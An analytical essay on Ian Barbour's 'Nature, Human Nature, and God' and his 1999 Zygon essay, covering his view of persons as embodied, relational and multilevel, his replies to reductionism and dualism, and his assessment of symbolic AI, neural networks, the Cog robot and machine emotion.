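# Ian Barbour's "Nature, Human Nature, and God" (2002) on Minds, Machines and Persons

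## The book and the 1999 essay behind it

*Nature, Human Nature, and God* (2002) is a short book in which the American physicist and scholar of religion Ian G. Barbour (1923–2013) works out what evolution, genetics, brain science and computing mean for Christian ideas about people and about God. Its chapter on neuroscience and artificial intelligence shares a title and most of its headings with Barbour's *Neuroscience, Artificial Intelligence, and Human Nature* (1999), an essay in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science. In the essay Barbour argues that a person is a single embodied and social being with many levels of organisation. He rejects both the idea that a person is a body with a soul added and the idea that a person is nothing more than nerve cells. He then considers, from this position, whether robots could have emotions, be conscious or deserve moral concern.

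Barbour came to these questions from physics. He earned his doctorate at the University of Chicago in 1950 with a thesis on cosmic rays, and was a teaching assistant to Enrico Fermi there. According to the Los Angeles Times obituary *Ian Barbour dies at 90*, the deadly possibilities of the Atomic Age raised questions for him that science could not answer, and he enrolled in divinity school. He then taught for more than three decades at Carleton College in Minnesota, first in physics and philosophy and later in religion. The Templeton Prize (1999) announcement, which named him that year's winner for "Progress in Religion", credits his first major book, *Issues in Science and Religion*, with drawing attention to dialogue between the two fields. He won the prize in March 1999, and the *Zygon* essay appeared that September. He was 75 when the essay came out and 78 when the book did, so the essay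 and the book are both late statements of views he had been developing since the 1960s.

### Four ways to relate science and religion

Barbour is best known for sorting the ways people relate science to religion into four types: conflict, independence, dialogue and integration. He set out this scheme in *Ways of Relating Science and Religion* (1990), a chapter of the book that came out of his Gifford Lectures in Scotland. *Barbour's Typologies* (2008), a Carleton teaching page, defines conflict as the claim that science and religion make rival literal statements about the same domain, so that a person has to choose between them. Scientific materialists and biblical literalists both make this claim. People who favour independence think that science and religion ask different questions, or use different languages, and so cannot conflict. Dialogue starts from common ground, such as similar methods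 or questions that scientists encounter but cannot answer scientifically. Integration goes furthest, with science and theology both contributing to one account of the world.

The theologian and physicist Robert Russell, in an overview for the website Counterbalance, lists three forms of integration: natural theology, theology of nature and systematic synthesis. Natural theology argues from features of nature to the existence of God. A theology of nature starts from a religious tradition and revises its doctrines where science requires it. In a systematic synthesis, science and religion both contribute to a single metaphysics, a general theory of what there is. The 1999 essay contains both a theology of nature and a systematic synthesis. Barbour revises doctrine when he writes that evolutionary history rules out a literal fall of Adam, and keeps the story as a symbol of self-centredness and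 estrangement. He attempts a synthesis when he offers Alfred North Whitehead's philosophy as a single framework for theology, neuroscience and computer science.

In 1990 Barbour supported dialogue and, "with some qualifications, certain versions of Integration". Gary De Boer (2003), in *Book Reviews*, reports that the introduction to the 2002 book gives the integration of science and religion as its aim. Integration is harder to achieve than dialogue, because scientists and theologians can have a useful dialogue and still disagree, whereas an integrated account fails if it requires either group to give up something it has good reason to keep.

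Barbour argues in the essay that theologians may need to reformulate their ideas in the light of science. He says they can also press scientists to examine their philosophical assumptions, but that scientific theories should be judged by their scope, consistency, fit with the data and fruitfulness for research. Applying this to neuroscience, he holds that the biblical view of human nature conflicts with the determinism and materialism of many neuroscientists but not with their data or theories. This argument depends heavily on whether one can separate the assumptions from the theories that cleanly.

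Cantor and Kenny (2001), in *Barbour's Fourfold Way*, argued that the fourfold scheme has little analytical use, especially for historians studying past encounters between science and religion. Barbour (2002) replied in *Zygon* in June, the month the book came out. Their objection is mainly about classifying other people, so it has little bearing on whether Barbour's own attempt at integration succeeds. He had already conceded in 1990 that particular authors may not fit neatly under one heading.

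### Dualism, reductionism and process philosophy

Barbour places his view of the person between two others. One is body-soul dualism, the view that a person consists of a material body and an immaterial soul or mind. Plato held that an immortal soul exists before the body, enters it, and survives its death. René Descartes gave dualism its best-known modern form in the seventeenth century, describing mind as a thinking substance that takes up no space and matter as a spatial substance controlled by physical forces alone. Barbour repeats the long-standing objection that it is hard to imagine how two such dissimilar substances could affect each other. Because he thinks scientists could neither prove nor disprove the existence of an immaterial soul, he bases his case against dualism on this objection, on biblical scholarship, and on the moral and social damage that feminist and environmentalist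 theologians attribute to dualist thinking.

Reductionism is the view that the smallest parts of a thing fully explain it or fully determine what it does. Barbour names these two claims separately. Epistemological reduction is the claim that one could in principle derive the theories of psychology from biology, and those of biology from physics. Ontological reduction is the claim that events among neurons or atoms determine everything that happens at the level of the person. Someone could think that psychology will never be derived from physics and still believe that atoms determine every human decision. Barbour rejects both claims, and he needs to, because a person whose thoughts have no effects of their own would not be the responsible agent he wants to defend.

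Barbour's example of a reductionist is Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and told readers of *The Astonishing Hypothesis* (1994), "You're nothing but a pack of neurons." In Barbour's reading, Crick saw only two possibilities, a supernatural soul or a materialist reduction, and equated the first with religion, unaware that many contemporary theologians had given up dualism. Barbour is right that Crick's list of options was too short, but he still has to show that another option is coherent.

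Barbour turns to process philosophy, the system of the English mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead (1861–1947). Whitehead held that the world consists of events, whereas most Western philosophers before him had held that it consists of substances, things that stay the same while their circumstances change. In his view, each event is defined by its relations to other events and its place in space and time, and an enduring thing is a succession of events that share a pattern. Descartes' difficulty in explaining how mind and matter interact arises only if they are two kinds of substance. Their interaction is less puzzling if both consist of the same kind of event, but to say this Whitehead has to attribute some degree of experience even to single cells.

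Process theology applies the same ideas to God. In Barbour's summary, God's character and purpose do not change, but interaction with the world affects God. This differs sharply from the traditional view of an all-powerful God whom nothing outside can affect. It also accounts for much of the book's subject matter beyond neuroscience.

### The chapters

The book has a short introduction and five main chapters. According to the headings in the publisher's contents list, the first chapter, "God and Evolution", covers the development of Darwinism, how biological processes work, and models of how God might act in nature, ending with the model that process theologians favour. The second, "Evolution, Genetics, and Human Nature", covers human origins, theological accounts of human nature, and how much freedom our genes leave us. The third is "Neuroscience, Artificial Intelligence, and Human Nature".

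"God and Nature: A Process View" deals with the limits of divine power. Some theologians hold that God could control everything but chooses not to. In a sentence quoted by De Boer, Barbour writes that for process thinkers the limits are "the product of metaphysical necessity rather than voluntary self-limitation". On this view, God never had unlimited power to restrain. The last chapter, "Theology, Ethics, and the Environment", has sections on God and nature, humanity and nature, and justice and technology.

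The book's other chapters add some of what the essay lacks. In 1999 Barbour says that a proper treatment of immortality would need a longer discussion of the process view of God than he can undertake there, and the book has a whole chapter on that view. An earlier chapter on genetics discusses whether genes determine what a person does, while the essay is mostly about whether neurons do. The environmental chapter is related to a point the essay makes only in passing, that a doctrine of souls drew an absolute line between human beings and other forms of life and so encouraged people to treat the rest of nature badly.

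### From conference paper to chapter

The essay began as a paper for a conference in Poland in June 1998, the fourth of five research conferences that the Vatican Observatory sponsored jointly with the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences in Berkeley. The proceedings appeared as *Neuroscience and the Person*, a volume of twenty-one essays. University of Notre Dame Press' description of the volume groups Barbour's contribution with those of the theologians Philip Clayton and Arthur Peacocke, as comprehensive accounts of human nature consistent with both theology and science. Several of the neuroscientists whose work Barbour discusses also wrote for the volume, among them Joseph LeDoux on fear and Leslie Brothers on social perception. The other contributors therefore partly influenced his selection of brain research, and a survey by someone outside that circle might have had a different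 emphasis.

*Zygon* printed a revised version in September 1999, with the permission of the volume's editors. In the *Editorial* introducing the issue, Hefner (1999) called the essay "truly magisterial" and thought that nobody could have treated the subject with such sophistication even five years earlier. An editor's praise for a contributor is weak evidence of quality, but Hefner's remark indicates how new the subject was for religious scholars.

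The book followed in 2002. The order of topics had changed, as the headings show.

| Order | *Zygon* essay, 1999 | Book chapter, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Self in Theology | Neuroscience and Selfhood |
| 2 | Neuroscience and Selfhood | The Self in Theology |
| 3 | Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature | Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature |
| 4 | Information, Systems, Levels, and Emergence | Philosophical Interpretations of Consciousness |
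| 5 | Philosophical Interpretations of Consciousness | Process Philosophy |
| 6 | Process Philosophy | (none) |

Barbour probably moved the neuroscience ahead of the theology at the start of the chapter to match the book's chapters on evolution and genetics, which also put the science first. The new order changes how the argument reads. In the essay, he draws a picture of the person from the Bible and then finds that neuroscience supports most of it, which invites the suspicion that he went looking for agreement. Readers of the book see the brain research first, so they have less reason to suspect this.

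The missing fourth part matters more. In about five pages of the essay, Barbour explains the ideas that let him speak of a person as having many levels, including how a whole can influence its own parts. No heading in the 2002 chapter corresponds to this part. The most likely new place for at least some of the material is the chapter on evolution, which has a section on models of God's action. In the essay, Barbour linked information and whole-part influence to proposals about how God acts, and referred readers to his paper "Five Models of God and Evolution" for the details. Fortress Press also lists information theory among the book's subjects. But this is an inference from titles and a blurb, and Barbour may have moved the part, spread it through other sections or cut much of it.

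If he did cut it, the idea of levels could still have stayed, because the essay returns to that idea under process philosophy. But there the idea rests on Whitehead's principle that every entity is what it is because of its relationships, whereas in the fourth part it rests on DNA, brain scans and computer networks. A reader who does not accept Whitehead's principle would then have less reason to accept the levels.

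The matching headings also don't show how much of the text Barbour rewrote for the book. Robotics advanced between 1999 and 2002, and the contents list doesn't indicate whether he updated his examples or changed his mind about any of them. It is therefore safest to credit the detailed arguments about minds and machines to the essay, and to cite the book only for its subjects and overall aim.

### A chemist's review

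De Boer, who taught chemistry at LeTourneau University in Texas, reviewed the book for *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith* in September 2003. He found Barbour well informed about current efforts at integration and thought the book's strength was its attempt to join fundamental scientific theories to a model of God and humanity. He also noted that Barbour draws heavily on Whitehead and relies on process theology throughout. He wrote that beginners may find the book dense and do better to start with Barbour's earlier books.

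His main reservation is theological. He thinks the strength may become a weakness, because Barbour emphasises God's presence within creation (immanence) over God's existence beyond it (transcendence). He expects some readers to be uncomfortable with "the fine line between process theology and pantheism", the doctrine that God and the universe are identical.

The line is firmer than De Boer's phrase suggests. He notes that Whitehead believed in a transcendent God, and in the 1999 essay Barbour describes a God who knows the world, acts on it and is affected by it, which makes little sense if God and the world are the same thing. Process theology does give up God's unlimited power, and a traditional Christian could object to that without mentioning pantheism. This is a particular problem for the project of integration, because the metaphysics meant to make room for both science and faith requires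 many believers to change their idea of God. De Boer says much less about the person. He lists artificial intelligence among the book's topics but does not assess Barbour's view of it.

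## What a person is: body, emotion, relationships and levels

Barbour does not number the steps of his case, but it comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Persons are embodied: thinking, feeling and choosing are activities of a living body.
2. Emotion is part of thinking, including the thinking that goes into a decision.
3. Selves form in relationships, through language and shared stories.
4. Organised wholes have properties and effects that their parts lack.
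5. So neither body-soul dualism nor reductionism describes a person correctly.

What Barbour says about embodiment, emotion and relationships counts mostly against dualism, and a materialist such as Crick could accept nearly all of it. Barbour's case against reductionism depends almost entirely on the premise about organised wholes.

### The body

Barbour argues that the Bible treats body and soul as aspects of one person. According to a standard Bible dictionary he cites, the Hebrew word *nephesh*, usually translated as "soul", means the life principle, or the self that has appetites and emotions, and never an immortal soul. When New Testament writers came to expect a future life, they described it as God raising the whole person. Paul wrote that the dead sleep until the day of judgment, when they will receive a "spiritual body".

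According to Metanexus' *Transdisciplinarity and the Unity of Knowledge*, the biblical scholar H. Wheeler Robinson argued as early as 1911 that the writers of the Hebrew scriptures were not dualists, and that later translators read dualism back into the texts. Theologians were therefore reading the Bible this way before brain science made souls unfashionable. Barbour does allow that both Hebrew and Greek thought had diverse strands, and that scholars still debate their influence on Paul. The Bible can only establish what a tradition taught about people, so evidence that the teaching is true has to come from elsewhere.

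Barbour draws on evidence from neuroscience. One patient with a brain lesion could write lucid prose but could not read it. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described patients who could not recognise faces but had no trouble recognising animals or objects. Certain neurons in a frog's visual system respond only to small dark spots, which helps the frog catch flies. Barbour takes this as a sign that perception evolved to serve bodily action.

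A dualist can accept all of this, because if a soul works through a brain, damage to the brain will interfere with its work. The neurophysiologist John Eccles defended a similar view, in which a self-conscious mind reads out the activity of brain modules. But the lesions make the soul's contribution hard to identify, since such specific abilities disappear with particular pieces of tissue. In Chapter 7 of his 1990 book *Religion in an Age of Science*, Barbour adds that dualists have trouble explaining how minds could have evolved, because dualism allows for nothing intermediate between matter and mind.

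### Emotion

Barbour says that in the Bible the heart is the seat of reason and will as well as feeling. His scientific support for linking thought and emotion comes mainly from LeDoux and the neurologist Antonio Damasio.

LeDoux conditioned rats to associate a sound with an electric shock, and measured their fear by the rise in blood pressure and heart rate when they heard the sound again. He found two neural routes to the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that is crucial for fear. A direct route from the auditory system allows a rapid response, while a slower route through the cortex lets the animal interpret the sound and distinguish it from others.

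Barbour points out that the slower route fits the work of psychologists who hold that emotion includes a judgment about danger. The direct route fits it less well, because a rat's fear involves very little thinking if it begins before the cortex has interpreted the sound. LeDoux's experiments also concern how thinking affects fear, but Barbour's premise needs evidence that feeling contributes to thinking, and for this he relies on Damasio.

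Damasio studied people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In the classic case, Phineas Gage recovered from a severe injury with his intellect intact, but he could no longer make decisions or follow social conventions. A patient with a prefrontal tumour watched films of violence and could describe the appropriate emotional reactions, but said he could not feel them. He too could not make decisions in daily life. Damasio concluded that both Descartes and modern cognitive scientists had neglected the role of emotion in cognition.

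These are only a few cases, and one injury could in principle damage both feeling and deciding even if neither depends on the other. Still, the cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that reason works best without interference from emotion. Someone who can describe the right reaction but can't run his own life seems to lack something that reasoning requires.

### Relationships

In the Bible God makes a covenant with a people, and Barbour infers that individuals are who they are as children, spouses, parents, citizens and members of that people. In Genesis God creates humanity "in the image of God", and Barbour prefers a tradition that identifies this image with the relation of human beings to God. Theologians have often identified it instead with a trait, such as rationality or free will. Barbour also treats sin as damage to relationships and redemption as their repair. Though he does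 not mention it, a practical advantage of the relational reading is that it includes newborn babies and people with severe dementia, who may show little rationality but are still in relation to other people and, for a believer, to God.

Barbour draws scientific support from Brothers, who used electrodes to record activity in a monkey's brain while it watched videotapes of another monkey's face. She found neurons that responded selectively to the other monkey's emotional expressions, and suggested that evolution has similarly prepared human infants to attend to adult faces. This is good evidence that primate brains are equipped for social life, but weaker evidence about selves, since an animal could have such neurons even if its identity did not depend on others.

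Parents attribute intentions, desires and feelings to their children, who learn from them how to talk about minds, including their own. People later maintain an identity by telling stories about themselves. They revise these stories as their goals change, and they borrow from the stories of their culture. This requires long-term memory, and Barbour sees the loss of that memory as the tragedy of Alzheimer's disease.

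All this supports the claim that relationships produce selves. Barbour makes the stronger claim that a self partly consists of its relationships. Suppose a woman has lived alone on an island for twenty years. Other people gave her the language she thinks in and most of what she remembers, but she still has both while living alone. Barbour could reply that she is still somebody's daughter and that her memories are about other people. That seems right about what her life means, but recordings from neurons cannot show whether her relationships are also part of what she is.

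### Levels and top-down causation

For Barbour, a level is a unit that is relatively integrated, stable and self-regulating, even though it interacts with units at its own and other levels. The brain's levels run from molecules through neurons and neural networks to the whole brain. The brain is part of a body, which takes part in a society.

Causation runs both ways between levels. In bottom-up causation, the parts influence the whole, as when a drug that alters brain chemistry lifts someone's depression. In top-down causation, the whole influences its parts. Barbour says higher-level events do this by imposing boundary conditions, meaning they set the circumstances in which lower-level laws operate but do not break those laws.

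He explains the idea with chess. The rules limit the possible moves but leave an immense number open, so nobody could work out the course of a game from the rules alone. Similarly, the laws of chemistry limit the combinations of molecules in DNA without determining the sequence of bases, the units that encode the genetic message. The message's meaning depends on how the whole system that reads it operates.

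The comparison with chess proves less than it seems to. The laws of chemistry alone don't fix a DNA sequence, just as the laws of motion alone don't fix the Moon's position, which also depends on where the Moon was before. Each base in a strand of DNA reached its place through earlier chemical events, and a reductionist will say that those events and the laws together determined the sequence. In chess, a player chooses among the moves that the rules allow. The dispute is over whether anything in nature similarly selects among the possibilities that natural laws allow.

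Barbour also cites brain scans of people who shut their eyes and think of images. The lowest level of their visual system, the one closest to the retina, becomes active without retinal input because higher levels feed information back to it. But those higher levels are also groups of neurons, so the scans record one part of the brain influencing another, which no reductionist denies.

Barbour uses these examples to support emergence, which he divides into a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, new forms of order and activity appear at higher levels. His examples include a fluid heated gradually from below. At a certain point a pattern of rotating cells suddenly forms, and nobody can predict which way they will turn. The stronger version adds that lower-level events do not determine higher-level ones, and that higher-level events have effects of their own. The heated fluid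 supports only the weaker version, because the direction of rotation, though unpredictable, may still depend entirely on tiny disturbances among the molecules.

A similar gap separates Barbour's two arguments about reduction. He has good evidence that theories do not reduce, since scientists have seldom derived a higher-level theory from an existing lower-level one. More often, they build new theories that connect neighbouring fields. Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski, whom he quotes, expect a chain of models linking adjacent levels of the brain, with explanations continuing at every level. In an example from the philosopher Lynne Baker, no study of neurons could confirm the report "I realized that I believed Hal was trying to embarrass me."

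But Churchland, one of the best-known materialists in philosophy, can expect psychology to keep its own theories and still think that everything a person does comes from events in the brain. Barbour gets from many levels of theory to many levels of causes by relying on critical realism, the position that successful theories refer, if imperfectly, to real features of the world. This makes it reasonable to think that beliefs and intentions exist, but it does not establish that they do anything beyond what the underlying neurons do. Barbour does not object to studying a system through its parts, which Counterbalance's *Five Models of God and Evolution* lists separately as methodological reduction.

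### Genes and freedom

Barbour takes up the same question about genes in a section of the 2002 book called "Genetic Determination and Human Freedom", which probably builds on a position he had worked out by 1990. He was arguing then against the biologist Edward O. Wilson, who had written that "genes hold culture on a leash". Barbour asked how long the leash was, and suggested that culture may be holding it today. People produce new ideas deliberately, in response to problems, and pass them on through language and institutions within a generation or two. Wilson accepted that people can choose which inherited impulses to favour or suppress, but he thought genes also control the values behind those choices. Barbour thought this left no room for real freedom. He held that people are agents with "at least limited freedom", whatever the constraints of their genes and culture.

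The idea of levels is useful here because what a gene does depends on the cell, the body and the society around it. In *Biology and the Freedom to Love*, the theologian Thomas Jay Oord repeats one of Barbour's examples, in which the common ancestors of bison and horses may have differed at first only in how they met danger. Weight and a strong skull helped the animals that charged their enemies to survive, while speed and agility helped those that fled. The behaviour of whole animals therefore determined which mutations were useful and in time changed the genes of their descendants, so a higher level influenced a lower one without breaking any law of genetics.

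The animals weren't necessarily free, since their tendency to charge or flee might have had genetic causes too. Barbour noticed the same gap in the work of Roger Sperry, a Nobel Prize-winning brain researcher who believed that mental states exert "downward control" over neurons. Sperry affirmed human freedom, but in his account it meant that thoughts, feelings, beliefs and ideals combine to determine behaviour. That counts as freedom if being free means acting on one's own reasons. Barbour seems to want more, because he says that causes from other levels never wholly determine what an integrated being does.

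Genetic determinism is also easier for Barbour to answer than determinism in the brain. Metanexus' *Nonreductive Physicalism and Free Will* notes that genes strictly determine little, if anything, in human life, and that philosophers now worry mainly about physical determinism.

### Libet's finger movements

In 1985, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet reported experiments in which he asked people to move a finger voluntarily and record the exact moment they decided to do it. Electrical activity in the brain called the readiness potential began up to a third of a second before that moment. Many people have concluded that the brain makes the decision before the person is aware of it.

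Barbour cites Libet only as an example of unconscious processing and draws no conclusion about free will. But his concept of a person is fairly easy to reconcile with Libet's result. The popular conclusion that the brain decides before the person does separates the brain from the person. That suits a dualist, who would expect the conscious mind to act before the neurons do. If a person is the whole organism, and most of its mental activity is unconscious, then the early brain activity is the person beginning to act. Barbour also follows Whitehead in thinking that consciousness comes late, as a by-product of experience that is not conscious.

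This creates a difficulty for Barbour, because a responsible agent presumably needs conscious aims that make some difference, and they may make none if awareness always comes after the action has begun. Libet's experiment does not show that it always does. His subjects had consciously agreed beforehand to move a finger and had no reason to prefer one moment to another, which is very unlike deciding whether to marry or change jobs. The Henry Center, a theology centre at Trinity International University, reports an argument by Jason Runyan that such experiments challenge free will only if it requires a conscious act of will to start every voluntary movement, a view Barbour does not need to defend.

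### The Star Trek transporter

The transporter in *Star Trek* sends information about all of an astronaut's molecules to a planet and reassembles the astronaut there. Barbour considers whether God might similarly hold complete information about people and recreate them in another realm, which would have something in common with the biblical idea of resurrection. He rejects the proposal as reductionistic because, he says, it assumes that molecular information is enough to explain and reconstitute the higher levels of a self. In his view, God knows people at every level, including their subjectivity, and this knowledge is "more personal than an inventory of molecules".

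Barbour here conflates explaining a self with reproducing one, though he separates the two elsewhere. Molecular information may well fail to explain a self, but copying the molecules might still reproduce it. The chemistry of ink does not explain a novel's plot, but a machine that copied every particle of ink and paper would copy the plot too, without any information about plots. If the higher levels of a person depend on how the parts are organised, a perfect copy of that organisation should reproduce them too. To deny this, Barbour would have to say that two molecularly identical bodies could have different minds, which would bring him close to the dualism he rejects.

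His view of relationships gives a better reason for doubt. If a person partly consists of a history with other people, a new copy lacks that history, even if it seems to remember it vividly. The astronaut's husband might reasonably ask whether he had married the person who stepped out of the machine. This is a reason to doubt that the copy is the same person, but not that it is a person with thoughts and feelings like the original's.

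### Crick, Dennett and Flanagan

Crick's research depended on how neurons are organised, although his phrase "pack of neurons" sounds like a denial that organisation matters. He proposed that consciousness arises when electrical oscillations of roughly forty cycles per second coordinate the firing of neurons in different regions of the brain. This synchrony is a property of a network, since a single neuron cannot be synchronised. Crick could therefore accept that a whole has properties its parts lack and still insist that the neurons together produce consciousness without anything else. Barbour's complaint that Crick ignored contemporary theology is not an argument against that position.

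The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that the unity and continuity of consciousness are illusions. He holds that the brain produces many competing "drafts" of what is going on, and that people are aware only of the winners. In one experiment he discusses, people see a disc and, very shortly afterwards, a ring. They say they saw only the ring, but also report that there were two stimuli. One of his possible explanations is that the brain reinterpreted the disc in the light of the ring. For Dennett, the self is the "center of narrative gravity" of such drafts, a useful fiction that gives order to a life.

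Barbour agrees that people construct their selves, so he needs to explain why a constructed self is not fictional. He borrows his answer from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. Flanagan thinks Dennett offered only two choices, a separate and enduring self or an illusion, and overlooked a third, a self that is built up over time and is real. On this view, the constructed self is real because a person's picture of who they are affects what they say and do.

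Flanagan is right that something constructed can still be real, as a mortgage is. His argument that the self is real because it has effects is weaker. A map of an imaginary island can cause people to set sail, but the island still doesn't exist. Dennett could likewise say that the brain's representation of a self affects behaviour although no such self exists. Flanagan would do better to say that the self just is this organised pattern of memories, plans and values, and he comes close to saying so. Barbour then has to show that the pattern has effects beyond those of the neurons that carry it.

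### Kim's argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued from the late 1980s onwards that a mental event cannot have physical effects of its own if it depends on brain activity but is distinct from it. Barbour accepts that a decision to stand up, for example, depends on activity in the brain. If every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, the brain activity is enough to set the legs moving. If the movement does not also have a second, separate sufficient cause, as a death might if two bullets struck at once, then a decision distinct from the brain activity does not cause it. The decision would then merely accompany the brain activity, as a shadow accompanies a moving object. Identifying the decision with the brain activity would restore its effects, but that is reductionism.

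Kim accepted that wholes have effects, and that a ten-kilogram table can do things none of its particles can, because its mass is the sum of theirs. Barbour's premise about organised wholes is compatible with Kim's view if it claims only this much. But Kim objected to a stronger kind of emergence, in which the whole contributes something beyond what its organised parts contribute together. Barbour needs this stronger kind for his case against reductionism.

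The 1999 essay does not mention Kim, so any answer to him has to come from what Barbour says on other matters. The most obvious answer relies on boundary conditions. In *Remembering Arthur Peacocke*, a tribute to his fellow theologian, Barbour (2008) describes Peacocke's view that higher-level events are real if they have effects, and that they have effects by setting boundary conditions. But the boundary conditions inside a brain are themselves arrangements of cells and molecules, so they are already part of the physical cause, and Kim would ask what the higher level adds.

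Barbour also asked in 1990 how natural selection could have favoured consciousness if it made no difference to behaviour. This is a strong objection to the view that consciousness is a by-product of brain activity with no effects of its own. It does not count against the view that consciousness is brain activity, since brain activity plainly helps animals to survive.

Barbour's best answer to Kim comes from process philosophy. Kim treats the decision and the brain activity as rival causes and assumes that the physical one is sufficient. Barbour holds that a single event has both an objective and a subjective phase, so the decision and the brain activity need not be rivals. He also holds that relationships make each thing what it is. Atoms in a cell behave differently from atoms in a stone, he says, and integrated beings keep some power to determine themselves. If that is true, a purely physical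 account of the parts leaves something out, and Kim's assumption is false.

This is a real answer, but it requires some inner side even in single cells, a claim that needs its own defence. It is also hard to reconcile with Barbour's assurance that top-down causation violates no lower-level laws. If those laws, together with the earlier state of the neurons, determine what the neurons do next, a decision cannot make a difference. If the laws give only probabilities, a decision might make a difference, but Barbour does not explain how it could do so without shifting the probabilities. A physicist can also explain why atoms behave differently in a cell by pointing to the other atoms around them, and Barbour gives no case in which that explanation falls short. Levels and top-down causation do not answer Kim by themselves, so Barbour's account can answer him only for readers who accept Whitehead's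 metaphysics.

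## Intelligence and emotion in machines

If, as Barbour holds, thinking depends on a body, on emotion and on life among other people, a computer that lacks all three should fall well short of human intelligence. This prediction can be checked, unlike most of his claims about top-down causation. His 1999 essay compares two traditions of research. Symbolic AI treats intelligence as the manipulation of abstract symbols by formal rules, while embodied AI builds robots that learn by sensing and acting in a physical environment. He thought embodied AI answered some objections to symbolic AI, but doubted that robots would soon share in human culture or feeling.

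### The four theses of symbolic AI

Barbour starts from a 1976 paper by the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. They held that well-defined symbols can represent a world of separate facts, and that brains and computers both produce intelligent behaviour by manipulating such symbols. He attributes four theses to the supporters of this approach:

1. Intelligence consists in manipulating abstract symbols according to formal rules.
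2. A computer is intelligent if its behaviour in performing tasks would count as intelligent in a human being (the Turing test).
3. The same program can run on different hardware, made of neurons or of transistors, with identical results (substrate neutrality).
4. The human brain works like a computer, with the mind as its software.

These theses are separable. The Turing test looks only at behaviour, so a machine could pass it even if the formal account of intelligence were wrong. Most of the objections Barbour reports are to the formal account.

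The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that people interpret language using common sense, background knowledge and experience that they never put into words. People learn to ride a bicycle by practice, not by studying physics or memorising rules, and the Dreyfuses thought that nobody could fully write down the resulting "knowing how" as a list of facts.

Symbolic AI did run into trouble of this kind. In *Creating in Our Own Image*, the computer scientist Noreen Herzfeld (2002) describes early programs that did well at chess, which has few objects and strict rules, but struggled with things a two-year-old can do, such as recognising a face in different settings or following a simple story. They also failed near the edges of their subject, where they needed common sense. The CYC project, which began in 1984 as a ten-year effort, tried to supply common sense as an enormous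 stock of facts. When Herzfeld wrote, it had not yet shown any sign of learning independently.

Terry Winograd's objections carry some weight because he wrote one of the field's early successes, a program for manipulating blocks. He later rejected the formal account. He took from Martin Heidegger the idea that people know the world mainly through practical involvement with it, and from Ludwig Wittgenstein the idea that language exists only in social life. He then turned to designing computers that help people communicate with each other.

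The Dreyfuses also called the formal account a new kind of dualism, because it lets people study software apart from hardware, as Descartes studied mind apart from body. The comparison is only partly right. Both views assume that the particular body makes no difference to the mind, but Descartes thought the mind could exist without a body, whereas a program does nothing until a machine runs it.

Barbour can't press this charge very far, because he accepts a modest version of substrate neutrality. In his discussion of levels, he writes that many different sets of connections can produce the same network properties. He also points out that symbolic AI need not be reductionist, since the laws of physics do not account for information.

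### Neural networks and Brooks's robots

In most AI systems of the time, a computer processed symbols one after another. In a neural network, many simple units work at once and affect one another without a central controller. Barbour describes a network that an instructor trains to read aloud. It converts combinations of letters into sounds for a voice synthesizer and adjusts itself over successive runs until the sounds are recognisable. The information is spread across the whole network, and repeating the training produces different circuits.

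The network appealed to Barbour for two reasons. Nobody has to write down the rules of pronunciation, so it avoids the Dreyfuses' main objection. A pattern also forms in the whole that nobody specified in the parts, as he would expect from his idea of levels. But the network doesn't understand what the words mean, and it has no body.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave his machines bodies. One of the first was Genghis, a six-legged robot with compound eyes. According to Counterbalance's *Embodied Robotics and Emergent Behaviors*, it combined simple behaviours such as chasing, standing up and walking over obstacles, and together these made it resemble a hunting insect. Brooks's principle was that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot doesn't need a detailed internal map of a room if it can keep looking at it.

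Barbour's main example is Cog, a humanoid robot that Brooks's group was building in the 1990s. He takes four features of the robot from an article by Anne Foerst (1998), a colleague of the group who had trained in both theology and computer science: *Cog, a Humanoid Robot, and the Question of the Image of God*.

Cog's builders believed that humanlike intelligence could develop only if it was embodied in a humanlike form, so they gave the robot a head, neck, torso, arms and hands that could move much as a person's do. They also distributed its functions. Slow processors in each joint controlled local movement, faster ones coordinated them, and the software consisted of small units, so the engineers could add an ability without disturbing the others.

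Cog's learning followed the order of a child's development. Foerst explains that the team set Cog the tasks of a newborn, such as taking turns, grasping objects and recognising faces, and wanted it to use each skill to learn the others. The fourth feature was social interaction. Cog practised the beginnings of eye contact, and the team hoped that its human shape would encourage people to treat it like a person. Foerst connects this with a feminist criticism of earlier AI, that the mathematicians who founded the field had picked chess and theorem proving as the marks of intelligence because they were good at both.

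Cog illustrates Barbour's view of the person very well, but it provides little evidence for that view. Foerst admitted that every newborn could do more than Cog, and thought the project would probably fail. Four years later Herzfeld reported that Cog could follow moving objects with its eyes and withdraw an arm when someone touched it. Cog would have had to achieve much more than systems without a body to show that intelligence needs one.

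### Recognising, expressing, simulating and having an emotion

Many AI researchers of the time thought emotion was irrelevant to their work. Barbour quotes one of them, Roger Schank, who wrote that a computer's ability to feel love "does not affect its ability to understand". Barbour's premise that emotion is part of thinking suggests otherwise. But a machine could recognise, express or simulate an emotion without feeling anything, whereas having an emotion would require it to feel.

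The computer scientist Rosalind Picard, whose name Barbour spells "Piccard", was working on computers that could recognize and express emotion. In Barbour's account, the kind of teaching program she had in mind would detect frustration from a student's face or heartbeat and slow down or explain more. A voice synthesizer would deliver a message in a suitable tone. A machine could do both without feeling anything.

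Simulation goes further because it gives the machine internal states that serve some of an emotion's functions. Fear serves mainly to avoid danger, and a programmer could give a robot that function directly. Aaron Sloman understood emotions as dispositions to behave in certain ways. He thought a computer could represent the causes of anger, its relation to a person's beliefs and the actions that follow from it, but he did not think the computer could feel angry.

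Picard left open whether computers might one day have emotions. If they did, she thought, their experience would differ greatly from ours, which depends on the biochemistry of a living body. She wrote that biology "may be uniquely able to generate feelings as we know them". The words "as we know them" limit the claim to feelings like ours, which may well need human biology, so it does not rule out other kinds of feeling in something else.

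Damasio's patient with the prefrontal tumour raises a harder problem for unfeeling machines. If every thinker needs feelings to make decisions, a machine that only simulates them, like Sloman's computer, should be about as helpless in daily life as the patient was.

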